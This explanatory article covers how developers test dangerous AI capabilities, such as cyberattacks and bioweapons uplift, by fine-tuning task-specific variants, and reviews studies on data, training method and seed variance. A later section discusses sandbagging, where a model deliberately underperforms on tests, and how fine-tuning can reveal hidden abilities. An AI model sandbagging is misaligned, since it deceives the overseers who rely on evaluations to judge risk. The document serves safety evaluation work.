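# Task-specific fine-tuned models in dangerous-capability testing: what one tested model shows about what could be built

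## What a task-specific fine-tuned model is and why it matters for safety testing

A task-specific fine-tuned model is an AI model that has been given further training, after its general training, to do one kind of work as well as possible. Companies build such models for ordinary purposes, such as software security. In safety testing, the work is dangerous, such as attacking a computer network or making a biological weapon. A developer builds the specialised model to find out how much its technology could contribute to that work if a determined person tried to get the most from it. Builders can make many different specialised models from one general model by varying the training data, methods and budget. A developer has time to build and test only a few of them, and the decision to release the general model may rest partly on the results.

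A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, the starting model, on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers, such as an expert's worked solutions to hacking exercises. In reinforcement learning, it attempts the exercises itself and receives a reward when an attempt succeeds. In *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to make gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity. Each resulting model is a task-specific variant, a version of the starting model fine-tuned to do one task as well as possible.

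### From a threat to a score

A dangerous-capability evaluation starts from a threat and tests what a model could enable someone to do. Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, counts a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. An evaluator therefore has to name the actor as well as the harmful outcome, since a state laboratory already has most of what a novice lacks. In its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind expressed the threat of cyberattacks as a cost. Its staff studied several high-impact attacks, estimated the cost of each step with experts, and considered how far advances in AI could lower those costs.

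Evaluators measure this with a proxy test, a safer task that draws on some of the same skills, because they can't let a model attack a real hospital's network. CyberGym, for instance, is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that tests AI systems on hundreds of real software vulnerabilities, which are flaws in code that an attacker could exploit. Proxies can mislead. The CSIS guide cites a study in which non-experts with an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants, using models from mid-2025, found that AI did not significantly affect whether people completed the multistage practical work.

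The proxy test gives a score, often the share of problems solved. The developer compares this score with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical capability. Because a test can miss some of a model's abilities, a careful developer also keeps a safety margin between the test result and the threshold.

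A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. A model that solves the problems has shown that it can solve others like them, but a model that fails may lack the ability, may have refused, may have had poor instructions and tools, or may not have been trained for the job. Lawrence Chan of the evaluation non-profit METR says in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that AI laboratories nevertheless rely implicitly on low benchmark scores to justify safety. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance through prompting, tools or fine-tuning. The more elicitation a test includes, the fewer explanations other than inability remain for a low score.

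### Four models a developer can test

The amount of elicitation in a test depends largely on which version of the model the developer chooses. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, is a fast and inexpensive general model. *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes a version that Google fine-tuned to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. One of the tests it reports was a search for flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A developer could set that same task to each of the following.

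The **released model** is the version that ordinary customers get, with all its safeguards. It may refuse a request to hunt for exploitable flaws in a browser, and a score near zero then reflects the refusal rather than the model's ability. In Google's test on new Chrome code, Popa and Flynn left out recent competitor versions later than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because they refused the tasks. Testing the released model shows a developer what customers can do with it today and is the natural way to check that the safeguards work, but it gives little idea of what would happen if someone bypassed them.

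**The helpful-only model.** A developer can remove that obstacle by using a version that is trained to follow instructions without refusing harmful requests but isn't specialised in any task. In the example, this would be 3.5 Flash without its refusals, searching V8. Google did some of its testing without safety guardrails, but Popa and Flynn do not explain whether that meant switching off filters around the model or using a model that had never learned to refuse. If only the filters are off, trained refusals can still lower the score. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that companies should publish results from before and after they add safeguards, since either alone can mislead, and reports that companies rarely test both. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an article from the research organisation FAR.AI, explains that without the earlier test,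 nobody can assess how much risk would follow if the safeguards failed.

Testers can run **the helpful-only model with a good scaffold**, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Google's scaffold for code security, CodeMender, can call the model several times and combine its findings in one report. Repeated calls help with a program the size of a browser because each call can follow different paths through the code. Running an unrestricted 3.5 Flash inside CodeMender would show what the general model can do with a good scaffold and no change to its parameters. Google's published CyberGym result, with up to five calls per report, combines CodeMender with the specialised model, so it doesn't show how much of the performance came from the scaffold and how much from fine-tuning.

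The task-specific variant here is Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. Over a fixed number of runs on V8, it found 55 distinct confirmed issues, compared with 47 for ordinary 3.5 Flash and 36 for Claude Opus 4.6. The fine-tuned model therefore found eight more issues than the general one, or about 17 per cent more. Popa and Flynn add that ten of the 55 were missed by both other models. Ordinary 3.5 Flash could have found at most the remaining 45, so at least two of its 47 issues were ones the fine-tuned model missed. Those two may be due to chance, as a second set of runs would probably produce a slightly different list. The figures come from a company describing its own product, cover only V8, and don't show how serious each issue was.

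Google also reports that in two hours 3.5 Flash Cyber found flaws in its public interfaces that would let an outsider run code remotely, as well as a memory flaw in a sensitive service. The model then produced a fully reliable exploit that got past two standard memory defences. Popa and Flynn give no result for ordinary 3.5 Flash on the same job, so the episode doesn't show what the fine-tuning added.

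### Adler's argument and the replies to it

Steven Adler brought the call for developers to test task-specific variants to a wider public in early 2025. He had previously led dangerous-capability testing for OpenAI, according to *Steven Adler*, a short author profile from Lawfare. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Adler (2025) wrote that companies do not run their safety tests on the strongest versions they can make, though people might assume they do. He said they leave out versions specially trained to show how far a model can go on a dangerous ability, such as designing novel bioweapons. He argued that companies that never examine these versions underestimate the risks their models could pose.

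According to Adler, only OpenAI had committed to such tests, and he could not confirm from public reports that it was running them. The Decoder later relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had done this testing only on older, less capable models. Adler responded that "the public deserves to know" if the company was not following through on its commitment, as quoted by Outsource Accelerator.

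Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, commented on Adler's essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. He recalled that in 2022, when his team was helping to start work on dangerous-capability testing, he had told colleagues that all of it would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part. They had agreed that it would, and that weaker techniques were enough for the time being. Almost three years later, he was surprised and sad to find that fine-tuning was still not the norm. Kokotajlo did not explain why a weak test would be worse than no test, but the likely reason is that a low score may falsely reassure a developer, leading it to release a model it would otherwise have treated with caution.

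Another commenter objected to Adler's title because the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on the day of release. Outsiders go on to fine-tune the model and build better scaffolds for it. Adler agreed that this was generally correct, but replied that companies sometimes have in-house versions specialised for a domain and do not seem to test even those. He thought it reasonable to expect that these versions might outperform the unspecialised ones.

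That answer defends a narrower demand than the title does. A company can reasonably test the specialised versions it already owns, but this leaves out the versions that others will make later. A specialised version can also appear after a newer general model exists. When Google announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber in July 2026, it already had the newer 3.6 Flash to compare it with. The argument also assumes that specialised training raises scores substantially above those of a well-equipped helpful-only model. If the gain were slight, leaving out the training would make little difference. Adler stated an expectation about the size of the gain but did not measure it. The V8 comparison is one measurement and found a modest difference, but it tested a variant that Google designed for defenders and for low running costs. A variant built to show the worst case might do considerably better.

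### Which systems count

A system is a task-specific variant if its builder changed a starting model's parameters through further training and did so for a particular task. What counts as a particular task is somewhat flexible, since finding, validating and patching vulnerabilities are arguably separate jobs that share many of the same skills. Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber meets both conditions on any sensible reading, but other systems are harder to classify.

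Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model. Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards and goes to approved organisations, as eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reports. Anthropic described part of the mechanism for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5: when a query to Fable 5 touches certain topics, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Redirecting a query does not train the main model. On Anthropic's description, Mythos 5.1 is therefore not a task-specific variant. It resembles a helpful-only model, except that it keeps some safeguards. Even fine-tuning a model to stop refusing would not make it a task-specific variant,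 because such training removes a general obstacle instead of building skill at a particular task.

A general model in a new scaffold is not a variant either, even if its score improves a lot. Putting an ordinary Gemini model inside CodeMender leaves the model's parameters unchanged. A model becomes a variant once a builder trains it with the tools. OpenAI's researchers gave gpt-oss a web browser while training it on biological tasks, which produced a task-specific variant. The browser is part of that variant's recipe, meaning the full set of choices behind it: data, method, settings, tools and computing budget.

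Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which Google introduced in September 2026, looks like the successor to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Its name suggests that it is the same kind of variant, but the published evidence does not settle whether it is one or a configuration like Mythos 5.1. Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that the Cyber model and the general 3.8 Flash have the "same foundational intelligence", and credits the gains in their shared core partly to rigorous training in cybersecurity. The difference it states plainly is in their safeguards. Help Net Security's *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash takes on bigger AI models* (2026) likewise gives the looser safeguards as the reason only vetted security teams can use the Cyber version. Google also writes that for this model it invested in vulnerability fixing from the start and gave it priority over exploitation, which may or may not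 refer to a separate round of fine-tuning. The CyberGym score of 86.2 per cent reported in Plumb (2026), *Google’s Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents*, does not settle the question, because a strong general model with few safeguards might reach it too.

Whether Google fine-tuned the Cyber version of Gemini 3.8 Flash separately affects what the safety tests cover. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), the model card for the general version, reports that the previous model, 3.7 Flash, reached none of Google's capability thresholds. Because Google also assessed 3.8 Flash as not materially more capable in the relevant domains, it concluded that 3.8 Flash was unlikely to reach them either. The card does not assess the Cyber version. If the two versions share their parameters, a finding about the underlying ability of one could also apply to the other. If Google fine-tuned the Cyber version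 separately, applying the finding to it would require further argument.

The capabilities of variants that nobody has built yet are similarly uncertain. Google trained 3.5 Flash Cyber for defence, drawing on a database of more than 700,000 open-source vulnerabilities and over ten years of results from its automated bug-hunting programme. Another builder could start from the same model, use other data and train it for attack. The achievable capability is the best score that a stated builder could reach from that starting model, with a stated budget and by a stated date. The capability gap is the achievable capability minus the best score among the variants tested so far. A developer who tests a single variant and finds it well below the threshold knows only that variant's score but still has to decide about release, so it matters what one low score shows about other variants.

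## How training data and technique produce different models for the same task

Published comparisons show that fine-tuning the same starting model with different data or techniques can produce quite different models, although some of the differences are smaller than they look. One variant's low score is therefore weaker evidence about the others than it would be if every sensible choice of data and technique led to roughly the same result.

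A builder first decides how many examples to collect, how carefully to check them and what range of problems they should cover. A stronger model often writes the examples. The builder then chooses supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a sequence of both, and decides what to reward if using reinforcement learning. The builder also decides whether the model has tools such as a terminal or a browser during training. The main numerical settings are the number of updates and the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. Training software saves copies of the model along the way, called checkpoints, and the builder keeps one. The random seed is a number that determines chance events in a run, such as the order of the examples. A builder can pick a seed but can't know beforehand whether it is a good one.

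Much of the evidence on security comes from capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system or decodes a file to recover a hidden string called the flag. A program can check the flag, so the exercises are convenient for training as well as testing.

### The amount, quality and coverage of the data

Two projects by the same five researchers, at Amazon and Monash University, allow an unusually close comparison of data sets. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) started from 6,188 public write-ups in which competitors explain how they solved an exercise. The researchers had one language model play the competitor and another imitate the computer terminal, producing 9,464 example attempts without running any of the original systems. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead built working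 copies of 658 exercises, let two language models attempt them, and kept 486 attempts that had captured the flag.

In both projects, the researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model family from Alibaba. They used supervised fine-tuning with the same learning rate and two passes through the data. The table gives the percentage of exercises solved by the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters.

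| Version of Qwen3-32B | Training examples | InterCode-CTF (91 school-level exercises) | NYU CTF (192 university-level) | Cybench (40 professional) | All 323 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No security fine-tuning | 0 | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| CTF-Dojo | 486 | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| Cyber-Zero | 9,464 | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |

CTF-Dojo produced most of the gain with about a twentieth as many examples. Its attempts came from systems that actually responded to commands, which may have made each example more useful, but the two data sets also cover different exercises. Cyber-Zero's larger data set had a clearer advantage in the smaller models. At 8 billion parameters, the overall score rose from 13.3 per cent to 23.2 with Cyber-Zero and to 18.9 with CTF-Dojo. A developer who had built only the CTF-Dojo version would have seen a little over half of the improvement that Cyber-Zero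 produced. The test procedures may have differed slightly, since the Cyber-Zero tests used one attempt per exercise and the CTF-Dojo tests used three.

More data of the same kind usually helped. The 32-billion-parameter model's score rose almost linearly as the number of CTF-Dojo examples increased from zero to 486, with no sign of levelling off. With Cyber-Zero data, using three example attempts per exercise instead of one raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the university-level test from 5.7 to 9.9 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues also varied the share of exercises included in the training set. With a tenth of the exercises, the same model scored 58.2 per cent on the school-level test, slightly below its score of 60.4 per cent with no security training. With all of them, it scored 73.6 per cent. Because each exercise contributed three attempts, including more exercises also meant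 more data, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wider coverage from that of more data.

Fine-tuning on too little data can make a model worse at the task. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *CyberForge*, used AI agents to insert 1,034 artificial flaws into real programs, then recorded models repairing them. They fine-tuned Gemma 4, Google's open-weight family, on the successful repairs. Before training, the 12-billion-parameter version scored 8.7 per cent on SEC-bench, a test of repairing real vulnerabilities. It scored 3.6 per cent after training on 220 examples, 12.1 per cent after 440 and 16.0 per cent after 880. A developer who stopped at 220 examples might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning does not help with this task. These models were trained to repair flaws, not to exploit them, so the results are only indirect evidence about offensive skill.

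The quality of training examples is harder to measure than their quantity. The CTF-Dojo team gave models public write-ups as hints while collecting examples, which raised the average number of exercises solved from 168 to 217 and so produced more successful attempts to draw on. The team then kept only attempts that produced the correct flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out that nobody using this filter examines how an attempt reached the flag before it becomes training data. Attempts that succeeded through a lucky guess or a shortcut therefore also pass.

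A builder can also train a model on general text about the subject before fine-tuning it on worked examples. *MiST* (2026) compared 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models given identical supervised fine-tuning, with and without an earlier round of training on cybersecurity text. The earlier round added 15.7 points on a test of applied security analysis and 11.1 on a test of classifying paired code samples. Results were also slightly but consistently better when training started from the raw model rather than the version that had already received Alibaba's general post-training. Alibaba has not released the raw version at 32 billion parameters. A developer that keeps such a version private has a better starting point than outsiders do, if its testers think to use it.

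*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that gains from fine-tuning in hazardous chemistry depended strongly on the source of the training data.

### Who or what wrote the examples

A model that writes training examples is called a teacher. Lbath and colleagues compared two teachers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and the largest Gemma 4 model, which has 31 billion parameters. Training Gemma on its own successful repairs raised its SEC-bench score from 58.0 to 64.7 per cent. Training it on GPT-5.4-mini's repairs raised the score to 72.7 per cent, close to GPT-5.4-mini's own 74.0. GPT-5.4-mini also supplied more usable examples, 1,194 against 880, which probably accounts for some of its advantage.

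The smallest Gemma solved 16 of 150 test problems (10.7 per cent) with the Gemma teacher and 14 (9.3 per cent) with GPT-5.4-mini as its teacher. This reversed the order seen in larger students, but the difference is too small to support a firm claim about which teacher suits small models.

The teachers also changed which problems the students solved. If a problem counts as solved when either of the two largest students solves it, the score rises to 82.0 per cent, higher than the score of either student or the stronger teacher. Some of that rise may come from having two tries, since a second run of one student might also solve new problems. Even so, a developer who tested only one of these students would miss problems that the other could solve.

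CTF-Dojo reports a small effect in the same direction. Qwen3-32B scored 29.4 per cent when trained on examples from one teacher model, 31.3 with those from another and 31.9 with both. Zhuo and colleagues credit the variety of teachers for the improvement, but the combined set was also larger than either part.

### Imitation, rewards and tools

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the skill shown in the examples, along with any clumsy habits they contain. With reinforcement learning, the model can find methods that no example contains, but it has to succeed occasionally, or there is nothing to reward. Builders therefore often use supervised fine-tuning first. *CUA-Master* (2026) describes training a model to operate a computer in this order, with supervised fine-tuning on verified attempts, then reinforcement learning in working computer environments to improve the model after supervised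 fine-tuning plateaus. The reward comes from an automatic check of the finished task.

Security researchers have also used reinforcement learning, sometimes on very narrow tasks. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (2026) mentions a model trained this way on generated cryptography puzzles. The CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero models learned only by imitation, and Zhuo and colleagues call reinforcement learning a natural next step. These models' best scores are therefore the best that this kind of imitation training has achieved from those starting models.

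In an experiment outside security, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. After supervised fine-tuning, 24 per cent of answers lacked the final line the prompt requested. A second stage of reinforcement learning cut that to 2.5 per cent. A control run with random rewards produced no such change, so the improvement came from what the researchers rewarded, not from the extra training itself. An automatic test that looks for an answer in a fixed place would score the model higher after reinforcement learning, even if its solutions were the same.

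The choice of reward can also change how a model fails while having little effect on its overall score. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), researchers trained models to write programs and varied how strictly they filtered the test cases used in training. At 32 billion parameters, the version trained with the strictest filter solved 61.7 per cent of the evaluation problems, and the version trained with all test cases solved 61.6 per cent. But strict filtering led to more programs that failed by exceeding their resource limits, so the two versions could easily have scored differently on an evaluation with tighter limits.

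Practice with tools matters because much of a security task consists of using them competently. Before fine-tuning, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma in the CyberForge experiments kept editing code without checking whether the edits worked, and it completed a cycle of editing and checking on only 20.7 per cent of problems. Fine-tuning on recorded terminal sessions raised this to 82.7 per cent, but the success rate among problems that reached a check stayed flat, so the model had learned a working routine more than it had learned to make better repairs. The 31-billion-parameter model already checked its work on 92.7 per cent of problems before fine-tuning, and it improved mainly by succeeding more often on the problems it checked.

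Student models even picked up a teacher's style. GPT-5.4-mini often writes and tests a change in one command. After learning from it, the 12-billion-parameter student did this in 55 per cent of its turns, up from 7 per cent. Lbath and colleagues used the same scaffold in training and testing, so these habits carried over directly. They might have been less useful in a different scaffold.

### Learning rate, training steps and the checkpoint

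A learning rate that is too low barely changes the model, while one that is too high can overwrite useful skills or make training unstable. The right value depends on the training method. Zhuo and colleagues used a rate of 0.000005, whereas Lbath and colleagues used one twenty times higher with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed. Each team kept its settings constant across its main comparisons, which makes its data sets easier to compare but doesn't measure how much a better learning rate would have helped.

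Longer training can destroy an ability the builder wanted to keep. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) tracked whether fine-tuned models still wrote out valid reasoning before answering. For Qwen3-8B trained on a chemistry data set, the proportion of responses with valid reasoning fell to about 10 per cent after 400 training steps and to zero by step 700. The same decline occurred with both random seeds tested, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A modified training method preserved much more of the reasoning.

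The last checkpoint is not always the best. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents built models from a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters. The last checkpoints from Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 40.8 per cent on medical questions and 70.5 per cent on programming. Selecting checkpoints by their scores on a separate development test raised the averages to 43.7 and 71.9 per cent. The separate test matters because a builder who picks the checkpoint with the highest score on the final test is partly selecting for luck on those particular questions.

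### The same recipe with a new seed

Repeating the same training recipe with different random seeds shows how much of the difference between two variants could be chance. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters (small by current standards), 2,100 times across four language tests, changing only the seeds. Their best run scored 77.3 per cent on RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. Earlier papers using the same model and set-up had reported about 70 per cent.

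One seed controlled the order of the training examples, and another set the starting values of the 2,048 new parameters in the final layer. The two contributed about equally to the spread in scores. The standard deviation, a measure of how far runs typically fall from their average, was about 7 points on RTE, which has 2,500 training examples, and about 0.3 on a sentiment test with 67,000. Some runs on the smaller data sets failed to learn at all. Dodge and colleagues also found better models when they checked each run frequently instead of only at the end, so a builder can gain from both trying many seeds and checking each run often. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports a similar contrast with five seeds per task, with a standard deviation of roughly 4 points on RTE and well under 1 on a test of matching questions.

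Large modern models can still score differently when only the random seed changes between training runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos spent weeks interpreting small differences between their Greek training sets, and built five more sets, before they tried repeating one recipe with new seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 per cent, a gap of 7.7 points that was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had been trying to explain. In the lowest-scoring run, 41 per cent of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10 and 3 per cent in the others, so unreliable formatting probably contributed to the drop.

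They then worked out how many runs a fair comparison would need. The number grows with the square of the ratio of the spread to the difference the builder hopes to detect. With a spread of 4.4 points, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 90 per cent chance of catching a real effect, detecting a difference of 6.3 points takes about 11 runs of each recipe. Detecting a difference of 3.2 points takes about 40, and they did not have the resources for either number of runs.

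Other recent studies found much smaller spreads. The programming models in *Correctness vs Efficiency* varied by half a point or less at 32 billion parameters and by 0.7 to 1.0 points at 7 billion, and their ranking stayed the same under all three seeds. In *SD-Search* (2026), a small model trained to search for answers had a standard deviation across five seeds of 0.8 points overall, but 2.2 to 2.8 on a test with only 125 questions. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) compares six reinforcement-learning methods on mathematics over three seeds. Most differences between methods exceeded the variation between runs, though the winning method was the researchers' own.

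This range matters for the security results because the CTF-Dojo and Cyber-Zero tables give one figure for each trained model and no spread across seeds. The 1.5-point difference between the two versions of Qwen3-32B could easily be chance. The improvement over the starting model is much less likely to be, because it appeared with both data sets and at all three sizes, and was about 10 points at the largest size. The 8-point advantage of GPT-5.4-mini as a teacher for the largest Gemma falls between these two cases. It would be convincing if the spread across seeds were similar to that of the programming models, but doubtful if it were similar to that of the Greek ones.

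Scores also vary when the same model is tested repeatedly without retraining. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 evaluations of each of nine finished models. Scores on mathematics tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the largest variation on two tests that had only 30 and 40 questions. Cybench also has 40 exercises, so solving one more raises the score by 2.5 points. Running the test many times on one variant reduces this noise, but it doesn't show what another training run would have produced.

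Seeds can also change how often a model refuses. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested 150 checkpoints, with five seeds for each recipe, on 440 unsafe requests. After four passes through one ordinary data set, a small Llama model complied with 73 or 82 per cent of the requests, depending on the seed. Compliance is a measure of safety behaviour, not dangerous skill, since a model can comply with a request and give a useless answer. The model also complied with far fewer unsafe requests when trained on its own answers than when trained on answers written by people.

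### Why the best variant depends on the test

Fine-tuning strengthens whatever helped the model do well on its training examples. That can include familiarity with one programming language, a way of using the terminal or a preferred answer format, as well as knowledge of the subject. All of these help on a test that shares the same features, but some may be useless on a different test, and training may have weakened other skills which that test requires.

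A model trained to detect flaws in code using a mixture of vulnerable functions and unrelated safe ones, for example, could score well by noticing that risky code tends to handle memory or user input, without recognising any mistake. A test that pairs each vulnerable function with its repaired version removes that cue, because the two look nearly the same. *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (2026) uses both kinds of test, and its results differed significantly with the composition of the training data. Scores also fell when the researchers altered the test code. Fine-tuning still raised Qwen3-8B's F1 score, which penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, from 38 to 54 on the paired test.

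The ranking of two variants can reverse from one task to another. In the *ParetoRSI-Gym* experiments, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built variants from the same Qwen3 model. Over three seeds, the final Claude Code variants averaged 70.5 per cent on programming and the Codex variants 63.9. On mathematics, the Codex variants averaged 65.1 per cent and the Claude Code variants 58.7, below the starting model's 65.3. The spread between seeds was wide in some cases, at nearly 7 points for Codex on programming, so the exact size of the reversal is uncertain.

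The evidence for reversals is weaker within security. CTF-Dojo's version of Qwen3-32B beats Cyber-Zero's on the school-level exercises, but only by one exercise out of 91, and loses on the university-level ones. The evidence is somewhat stronger for the smallest CyberForge student. The version taught by Gemma solved two more problems than the version taught by GPT-5.4-mini on SEC-bench, which uses the same programming languages as the training data. On PatchEval, which uses three other languages, the version taught by GPT-5.4-mini solved about 21 problems (9.1 per cent) and the version taught by Gemma about 12 (5.2 per cent).

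Skill at a related task may not transfer at all. Zhuo and colleagues tested SWE-agent-LM, a family of models that other researchers had fine-tuned to fix ordinary software bugs. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 12.7 per cent of the security exercises, compared with 23.2 per cent for a similar Qwen2.5 model without that specialised training. The 7-billion-parameter version solved none. Zhuo and colleagues inspected its attempts and found that it had not followed basic instructions, apparently because it had adapted too closely to fixing bugs. After they fine-tuned it on the Cyber-Zero examples, it solved 16.7 per cent, almost the same as the 16.8 per cent solved by an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size trained on the same data.

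## When fine-tuning reveals an ability and when it teaches one

The small bug-fixing model that had solved none of the security exercises solved 16.7 per cent of them after more fine-tuning. The extra training may have restored an ability that the earlier specialisation had suppressed, or it may have taught the model a new one. The scores would look the same in both cases. The difference matters to a developer because an outsider may need only a few examples and a little computing power to bring out an ability the starting model already has, but would have to find or produce the training material for one it lacks.

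### No ceiling without a budget

Given enough suitable data, fine-tuning can raise a model's score on almost any narrow test. For example, a model would very probably do better on a test of virology knowledge after further training on a billion tokens (words or parts of words) of virology papers. It might improve even if its general training had included the same papers, because it would have seen them more recently. One objection to fine-tuning tests is therefore that if every model can pass with enough training, a pass reveals little about the particular model, and a model may fail only because the tester stopped training it too early.

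Defenders of the tests reply that people who would misuse a model would fine-tune it too. If a developer keeps the parameters on its own servers and doesn't let customers fine-tune, a test of the model as customers receive it may be enough. Once the developer publishes the parameters, or someone steals them, people who want to cause harm can train the model for the task they have in mind. A test without fine-tuning then measures a model that those people would not use.

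The reply makes a convincing case for fine-tuning but doesn't settle how much to do. A lone criminal and a state laboratory would reach different scores from the same starting model, so a tester can't determine the limit of what someone could build without specifying the builder and the budget. The definition of achievable capability therefore includes both. The test also has to measure an ability worth worrying about. A model fine-tuned on a billion tokens of virology text could answer written questions very well and still be of little help to someone struggling with a cell culture.

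### Checkable tasks and small training sets

A narrower question is whether training can bring out abilities a model already has. Researchers who worry about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, have debated a hypothesis about this. Under this hypothesis, existing training methods will almost always get a model to do a task if it is able to and its testers can check whether it has succeeded. The hypothesis does not cover models far more capable than people.

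Capture-the-flag exercises are a good example of a checkable task. But if the testers can't solve an exercise themselves, they depend on reinforcement learning, which doesn't work when the model fails every time, whether on purpose or not. A weaker version of the hypothesis therefore covers only tasks that the testers can already do, because they can write example solutions for those and use supervised fine-tuning.

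Both versions depend on what it means to say that a model "can do" a task. If it means that the model does the task after a little fine-tuning, the hypothesis is true almost by definition. One proposed fix is to count a model as capable if a small set of examples, at most about 1,000, would bring out the behaviour. Competent people who know the task would write the examples, without tailoring them to the model's quirks. The set can be hypothetical, since nobody who knows the task may be available. Testers may spend much more on getting the model to perform, perhaps 1 per cent of its original training cost, or $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train.

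Those two budgets make the hypothesis testable, because it now predicts that wherever a small, well-made training set would work, well-funded testers can succeed without it. But the larger budget is realistic only for a handful of abilities, since spending 1 per cent of the original training cost on each of 1,000 abilities would come to ten times that cost. Cheaper attempts will sometimes fail for ordinary reasons, such as a badly chosen learning rate, and those failures would not show whether the model was sandbagging.

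### Three models with the same low score

Suppose three models all score near zero on a hacking test, and fine-tuning could bring each of them to 50 per cent. The first needs 50 examples, the second needs 50,000, and the third needs facts that its training never included, such as the details of an unpublished software flaw.

The model that needs 50 examples is capable under the small-dataset definition, and the hypothesis predicts that its developer can bring the ability out. This is the clearest case for including fine-tuning in a safety test, because a developer who relied on prompting would miss an ability that almost anyone with access to the parameters could easily recover.

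The model that needs 50,000 examples is not capable under the definition, so the hypothesis does not apply to it. A builder could still make the dangerous variant. Cyber-Zero generated nearly 10,000 example attempts, so a well-funded group could plausibly produce several times as many. Whether a model counts as capable also depends on which examples the tester has. With CTF-Dojo's small data set, most of Qwen3-32B's improvement on the security exercises came within the limit of 1,000 examples, but a tester who had only the Cyber-Zero data might have concluded that it took far more.

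New facts cause a different problem, because the definition depends on the number of examples and not on how much information each one contains. A few examples might be enough to teach a model the details of one software flaw, so under the definition, the model would count as already able to exploit a flaw it had no information about. For a safety test, it matters more whether the builder could get the facts. If they are public, the builder can add them to the training data or let the model look them up. A builder who has secret facts already has much of what the attack requires, so the model contributes less.

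The limit of 1,000 examples is a reasonable rule for deciding when to suspect sandbagging, but a poor one for judging what someone intent on misuse could build.

### Measuring what the training added

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, distinguish revealing an ability from creating one by what the starting model can practically produce with a limited budget. If the model already solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, training that makes the solution common has revealed an ability. Training has created an ability if it lets the model produce something it would not have produced in any practical number of attempts. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either, depending on where the examples or attempts come from.

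Their mathematics explains how revealing a rare ability can look like creating one. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the training rewards good answers but also penalises the model for moving away from its starting behaviour. In the ideal case, the effect on any two answers, A and B, is:

*new odds of A over B = old odds × e^((reward for A − reward for B) / β)*

Here e is about 2.718, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a wrong answer is 1,000 times as likely as the right one, and the right answer earns a reward of 1 while the wrong one earns 0. With β at 0.1, the odds of the right answer rise by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which makes it 22 times as likely as the wrong one. On a test that takes one answer per question, the model would go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding, even though it could already produce the right answer occasionally before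 fine-tuning. If the starting odds are zero, multiplying them leaves them at zero, and the builder has to add new information or a better way of searching.

Li and Liu argue from theory and report no experiments. In practice, a tester can sample the starting model many times and see whether it ever succeeds, but a model that hides an ability may fail in every sample even though a single training example would bring the ability out.

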